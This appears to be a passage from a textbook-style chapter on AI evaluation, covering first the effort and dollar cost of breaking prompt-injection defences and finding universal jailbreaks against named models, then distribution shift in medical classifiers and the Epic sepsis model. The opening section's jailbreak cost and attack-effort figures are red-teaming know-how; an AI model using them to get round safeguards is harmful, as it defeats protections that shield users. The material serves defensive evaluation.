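Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, so they assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, as security researchers normally do. Developers can fairly object that no real attacker has unlimited resources, and that a defence may be worth having if it makes attacks difficult. Nasr and colleagues accept that some protections, such as encryption, are secure because breaking them takes too much computation, but a defence that can be broken with a day's computing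 on rented chips isn't comparable.

Their reply justifies the method, but a team deciding whether to launch also needs to know how much effort an attack takes. Most of the twelve defences took little effort to break. The median successful search in the table took between 14 and 46 queries, though the program could see the agent's output and, for the separate classifiers, their confidence scores. An outsider without that access would have to practise on their own copy of the assistant. *PIArena* (2026) reports similar effort for another automated attack. On one set of questions, the attack needed an average of one to two rounds against six defences and 4.6 against a seventh, and each case took about eight seconds.

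Researchers have proposed several ways to include effort in the score. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per target by the attack success rate to get the effort per success. Suppose attackers spend an average of 10 queries per target on an undefended model and succeed half the time. Each success then takes 20 queries. If they spend 40 per target on a defended model and succeed 10% of the time, each success takes 400 queries, 20 times as many.

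*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives a successful attack less credit the more queries it uses. With the paper's settings, a success that uses its full query budget still earns at least 0.8 of a point. A defence that made every successful attack use its full budget could therefore lower the score by at most a fifth, so the budget curve is more informative.

Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost in dollars. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks and had an experienced tester put together another 500. Their imagined attacker tries each jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. The cost is approximately

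price per attempt × jailbreaks tried before one works × attempts per jailbreak

In July 2026, a universal jailbreak from the random set cost about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks that worked on Grok and 18 that worked on Gemini. The tester's smaller set contained 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, so skill matters a great deal. The search method also matters, since without the quick first check, the typical cost in a single field rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini.

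None of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the same reasoning as for the 300 clean attempts, Timm and colleagues put the cost for these models at at least $14,200 per field. This minimum assumes an attacker who draws at random from their collection. Partly because of the expense, they left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. They note that these methods can work best against the most robust models. An attacker who uses them might pay less than $14,200, or might never succeed.

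The objection about resources is therefore weak for defences that fail within a few dozen queries. It is stronger for the best-protected models, where fixed attacks fail and outside testers have needed many hours to find a jailbreak. Even there, an attacker can spread the cost over many victims. If a planted instruction costs $10,000 to develop and works on 5,000 copies of the email assistant, the attacker pays $2 per inbox. The team should compare that figure, rather than the cost of the first success, with what a password-reset message is worth.

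## Testing against the shifts a system will meet

The team has to find the hospital classifier's weak points by choosing the right test data, because no attacker is looking for them. Developers usually shuffle all their images and set some aside at random. Each scanner, site and season then supplies about the same share of the training and test images, so the test measures accuracy under the same conditions as training. A patient with three X-rays may even have two in the training set and one in the test set.

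### Splitting data to match the conditions of use

A better split reproduces the difference between the data the team has and the data the classifier will meet.

| Expected condition | What goes into the test set |
|---|---|
| A new hospital | All images from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Next year's patients | Images taken after a cut-off date, with only earlier ones in training |
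| A new make of scanner | All images from one make |
| Familiar groups in new proportions | Images from every group, with a separate score for each |

The team also needs to choose the classifier's settings on a hospital outside the training data and test on another, because a hospital used for tuning is no longer new. With five hospitals, it can train on three, choose settings on the fourth and test on the fifth, then rotate the roles to see how much the result depends on which hospital it tests on. If the team then trains the final classifier on all five, it has none left for testing and will need to run a trial at a sixth.

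*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in real use. One contains small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. An ordinary classifier got 93.2% right on new patches from the hospitals it had trained on, but only 70.3% at a hospital it had never seen. Earlier research suggests that the main difference between such hospitals is how they stain their slides.

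Another dataset contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The model's score fell from 47.0 on cameras seen in training to 31.0 on new ones. The score combines the share of each species' animals that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species, and it counts rare species as much as common ones.

All ten datasets show a drop because Koh and colleagues selected datasets that did. They left out several in which the shift did little harm, including one on recognising objects from cars in new locations. WILDS therefore shows how large the drop can be, but not how often one occurs. Three training methods designed for shifts scored between 59.5% and 68.4% on the tissue from the new hospital, no better than ordinary training. The WILDS team later added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets so that developers could also test methods that adapt to a new site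 before labels are available.

### Unfamiliar images and difficult ones

A model can score lower at a new site because the task is harder there, rather than because the data shifted. Koh and colleagues describe a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder for any model to tell apart, wherever its training images came from. A fair comparison keeps the test images the same and changes only the training data. A model trained partly on images from the test regions scored 63.3% there, and one trained without them scored 49.6%, so the shift accounts for about 14 points.

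The hospital team can use the same comparison at a site with poor results. It swaps half of that site's images into the training set and tests on the other half. If accuracy rises to the level of the other sites, the classifier only lacked training images from that site, and more of them will help. If accuracy hardly changes, the images may be blurred or the diagnoses unreliable, and the site may need a better scanner or a second reader.

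### What an average over five sites hides

Suppose the team tests the classifier on 400 images from each of five new sites, and it gets 97%, 96%, 95%, 94% and 78% right. The average is 92%. For an accuracy a measured on n images, the 95% interval is roughly

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

For all 2,000 images together, this gives 92% plus or minus 1.2 points, or 90.8% to 93.2%. None of the five sites has an accuracy in that narrow range. The worst site produced 88 of the 160 errors. Its interval is 78% plus or minus 4 points, so bad luck in drawing its 400 images can't explain why its accuracy is so far below 92%.

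The average also depends on the mix of images in the test. If the worst site supplied half of all patients and the others shared the rest equally, the average would be about 87%, even though the classifier's performance at each site would be unchanged.

These intervals apply only to the five tested sites, not to a sixth. If the five are a random sample of hospitals, one failure among them is consistent with the system failing at anywhere from 0.5% to 72% of hospitals. Narrowing that range would require more sites, not just more images from these five. The 400 images may also be too few for the measure that matters most. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, the images include only 120 cases, but the requirement set earlier was 200 confirmed cases for each make of scanner, which would take about 670 images per make.

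With thousands of small groups, the lowest score is mostly due to chance, so a percentile works better. On the product reviews in WILDS, a model that predicted star ratings was right 71.9% of the time on average, but only 53.8% of the time for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The email assistant's developers could split their data by user and also report the 10th percentile.

### The Epic sepsis model

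Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can quickly lead to organ failure. Epic Systems, whose software stores the patient records of more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that predicts sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version from data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

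A test of Epic's sepsis model used the scores it had calculated every 15 minutes during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the test found 0.63. At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of patients, yet missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't treated promptly on their own.

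A hospital could have learned all this from its own records before it showed anyone an alert. But testing at new hospitals might not have revealed the problem if the tests had used Epic's labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the discrepancy to how Epic defined those labels. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated each one from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores from after a doctor had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

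The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. These orders predict sepsis because a doctor already suspects it, much as the portable scanner's mark predicts pneumonia. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, in which the model did no better than chance on data from before any tests or treatment. The test split therefore has to match when the model will be used, as well as where.

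Results for the first version varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from earlier external tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

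Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and a current clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment:

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
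|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites. Most of the new version's alerts are still false, and Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold. The Michigan test excluded 30% of sepsis cases because those patients fell ill within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, and the model isn't reliable without one. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

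### Models that tie on the usual test

A sound training procedure can also produce a poor model by chance. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may rely on different features, and a team can't use the held-out score to choose between them.

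"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random starting point for training. On ordinary test photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs didn't help to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Larger models first trained on a much bigger collection of images did better and varied less, but the problem remained.

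D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies did about equally well on the types of camera in the training data, but their performance diverged on a type they hadn't seen. The training data doesn't determine which feature a model learns here, so one of the copies may already be good, and choosing it needn't reduce ordinary accuracy. In the scanner mark case, the training data rewards the wrong feature, so every copy is likely to learn it.

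The hospital team could therefore train ten copies of the model, compare them on a make of scanner that none had seen, keep the best, and test it on another unseen make. The team can also test for a suspected shortcut without data from a new site, by pasting the scanner's mark onto healthy images and counting how many of the model's answers change.

### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

These results seem to conflict with *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which found that accuracy after a shift closely tracks ordinary accuracy. The pattern held for photographs, satellite images and wildlife camera images, and across different model types, amounts of data and training lengths. An earlier section used this relationship to calculate effective robustness.

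The two findings are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, and across that range the better model usually stays better. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with the same ordinary accuracy and looked at how they still differed. A team choosing between classifiers that score 80% and 95% can expect the second to do better at a new site, but the ordinary score won't help it choose between two that score 95%. Even when the models keep their order, they can all lose 20 points of accuracy.

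The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for the tumour dataset described above, whose tissue images from different hospitals make it the closest of these cases to the pneumonia classifier. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the correlation, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. An X-ray archive with some wrong diagnoses and a mark in the corner of its images would have both problems.

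### Artificial distortions and real changes

Blurring or darkening existing images takes much less work than collecting new ones, and the labels stay the same. Testing a model on the altered images shows how it responds to one known change. Koh and colleagues mention a case in which training on artificially blurred images improved results on photographs with real blur.

The benefit often doesn't extend to other changes. Koh and colleagues cite *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), by Taori and colleagues, among other studies showing that a model can withstand artificial corruptions and still do badly on photographs that someone else has collected. They also cite a method that made models more robust on a standard set of photographs but consistently less robust on satellite images. Moving to a new hospital changes the scanner, the patients and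 the technicians' habits all at once, and a blur filter imitates only a small part of that. The hospital team can use distortions to find faults early and cheaply, but doing well on them can't replace testing on images from another site.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A new site often has many images but no confirmed diagnoses. Several methods estimate the model's accuracy from the images and its outputs alone, and each depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

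The simplest way to estimate accuracy at a new site without labels is to average the model's confidence on images from that site. If a classifier is calibrated, it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Suppose it gives 98% confidence to 600 images and 80% to another 400. The estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 80%, or 90.8%. The estimate depends on how well the model is calibrated at the new site. Two of the retinal models were calibrated almost identically on every familiar camera but very differently on the new one, so the method could have worked for one and failed for the other.

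Another method estimates accuracy at a new site by reweighting old results. It multiplies each group's accuracy at the old site by that group's share of patients at the new one, then adds the results. If the classifier is right for 96% of younger patients and 88% of older ones, and 70% of the new site's patients are older, the estimate is 90.4%. This works if only the inputs have changed and the old data contains examples of every kind of new input. It can't estimate accuracy on a new make of scanner, because there are no old results from that scanner to reweight.

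If only the frequency of the disease has changed, the share of flagged images reveals the new frequency. Let s be the share of pneumonia cases the classifier flags, f the share of healthy patients it flags, and q the share of all new images it flags. Then

frequency = (q − f) / (s − f)

If the classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia (s), 10% of healthy patients (f) and 14% of all images (q), the formula gives a pneumonia frequency of 5%, and the team can work out how many flags are correct. But suppose the new scanner also raises the false alarm rate among healthy patients to 14%. The classifier then flags 17.8% of images, and the formula, still using 10% for f, gives a frequency of almost 10%. The team would mistake the extra false alarms for more pneumonia.

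Comparing two models' answers gives a lower bound on their error without labelled data. Where the answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the models' average error is at least half the rate at which they disagree, whatever has shifted. Pairs of the 50 image classifiers disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Their average error on the unusual photographs therefore had to be at least 25%. It was actually 74%, because the models often made the same mistake. This check can therefore reveal high error but can't rule it out.

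No method of this kind can detect a change like the new diagnostic guideline described earlier, which lowers accuracy without altering the images or the model's outputs.

### A silent trial beside existing practice

When a team can't defend these assumptions, it can run the model at the new site without letting anyone act on its scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. They trained it on local records from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the software stored the scores where clinicians couldn't see them.

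Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89. But 68% of these were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis, so most were presumably easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which often means the doctor suspects sepsis. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 to 0.94 across three official definitions.

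A silent trial avoids a problem that affected the test at four health systems, where the model was already sending alerts. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under the definition used there, those orders help qualify the patient as a sepsis case. The alerts could therefore cause some of the labels that seem to confirm them. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the launch, which suggests the effect was small.

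The labels in a silent trial still come from existing practice, so cases that doctors miss count as healthy. The hospital again needs second readings of a random sample to estimate how many cases were missed. A silent trial also can't show whether doctors would respond well to the scores. Testing that requires a further trial with a few wards or radiologists.

Before the trial, the team should write down which results would stop the launch. If a new site confirms ten pneumonia cases a week, it needs 20 weeks to reach the required 200. The team can stop sooner if the classifier is very bad, for example if it misses ten of the first 20 cases. A classifier that catches 90% of cases would do that badly less than once in 100,000 trials.
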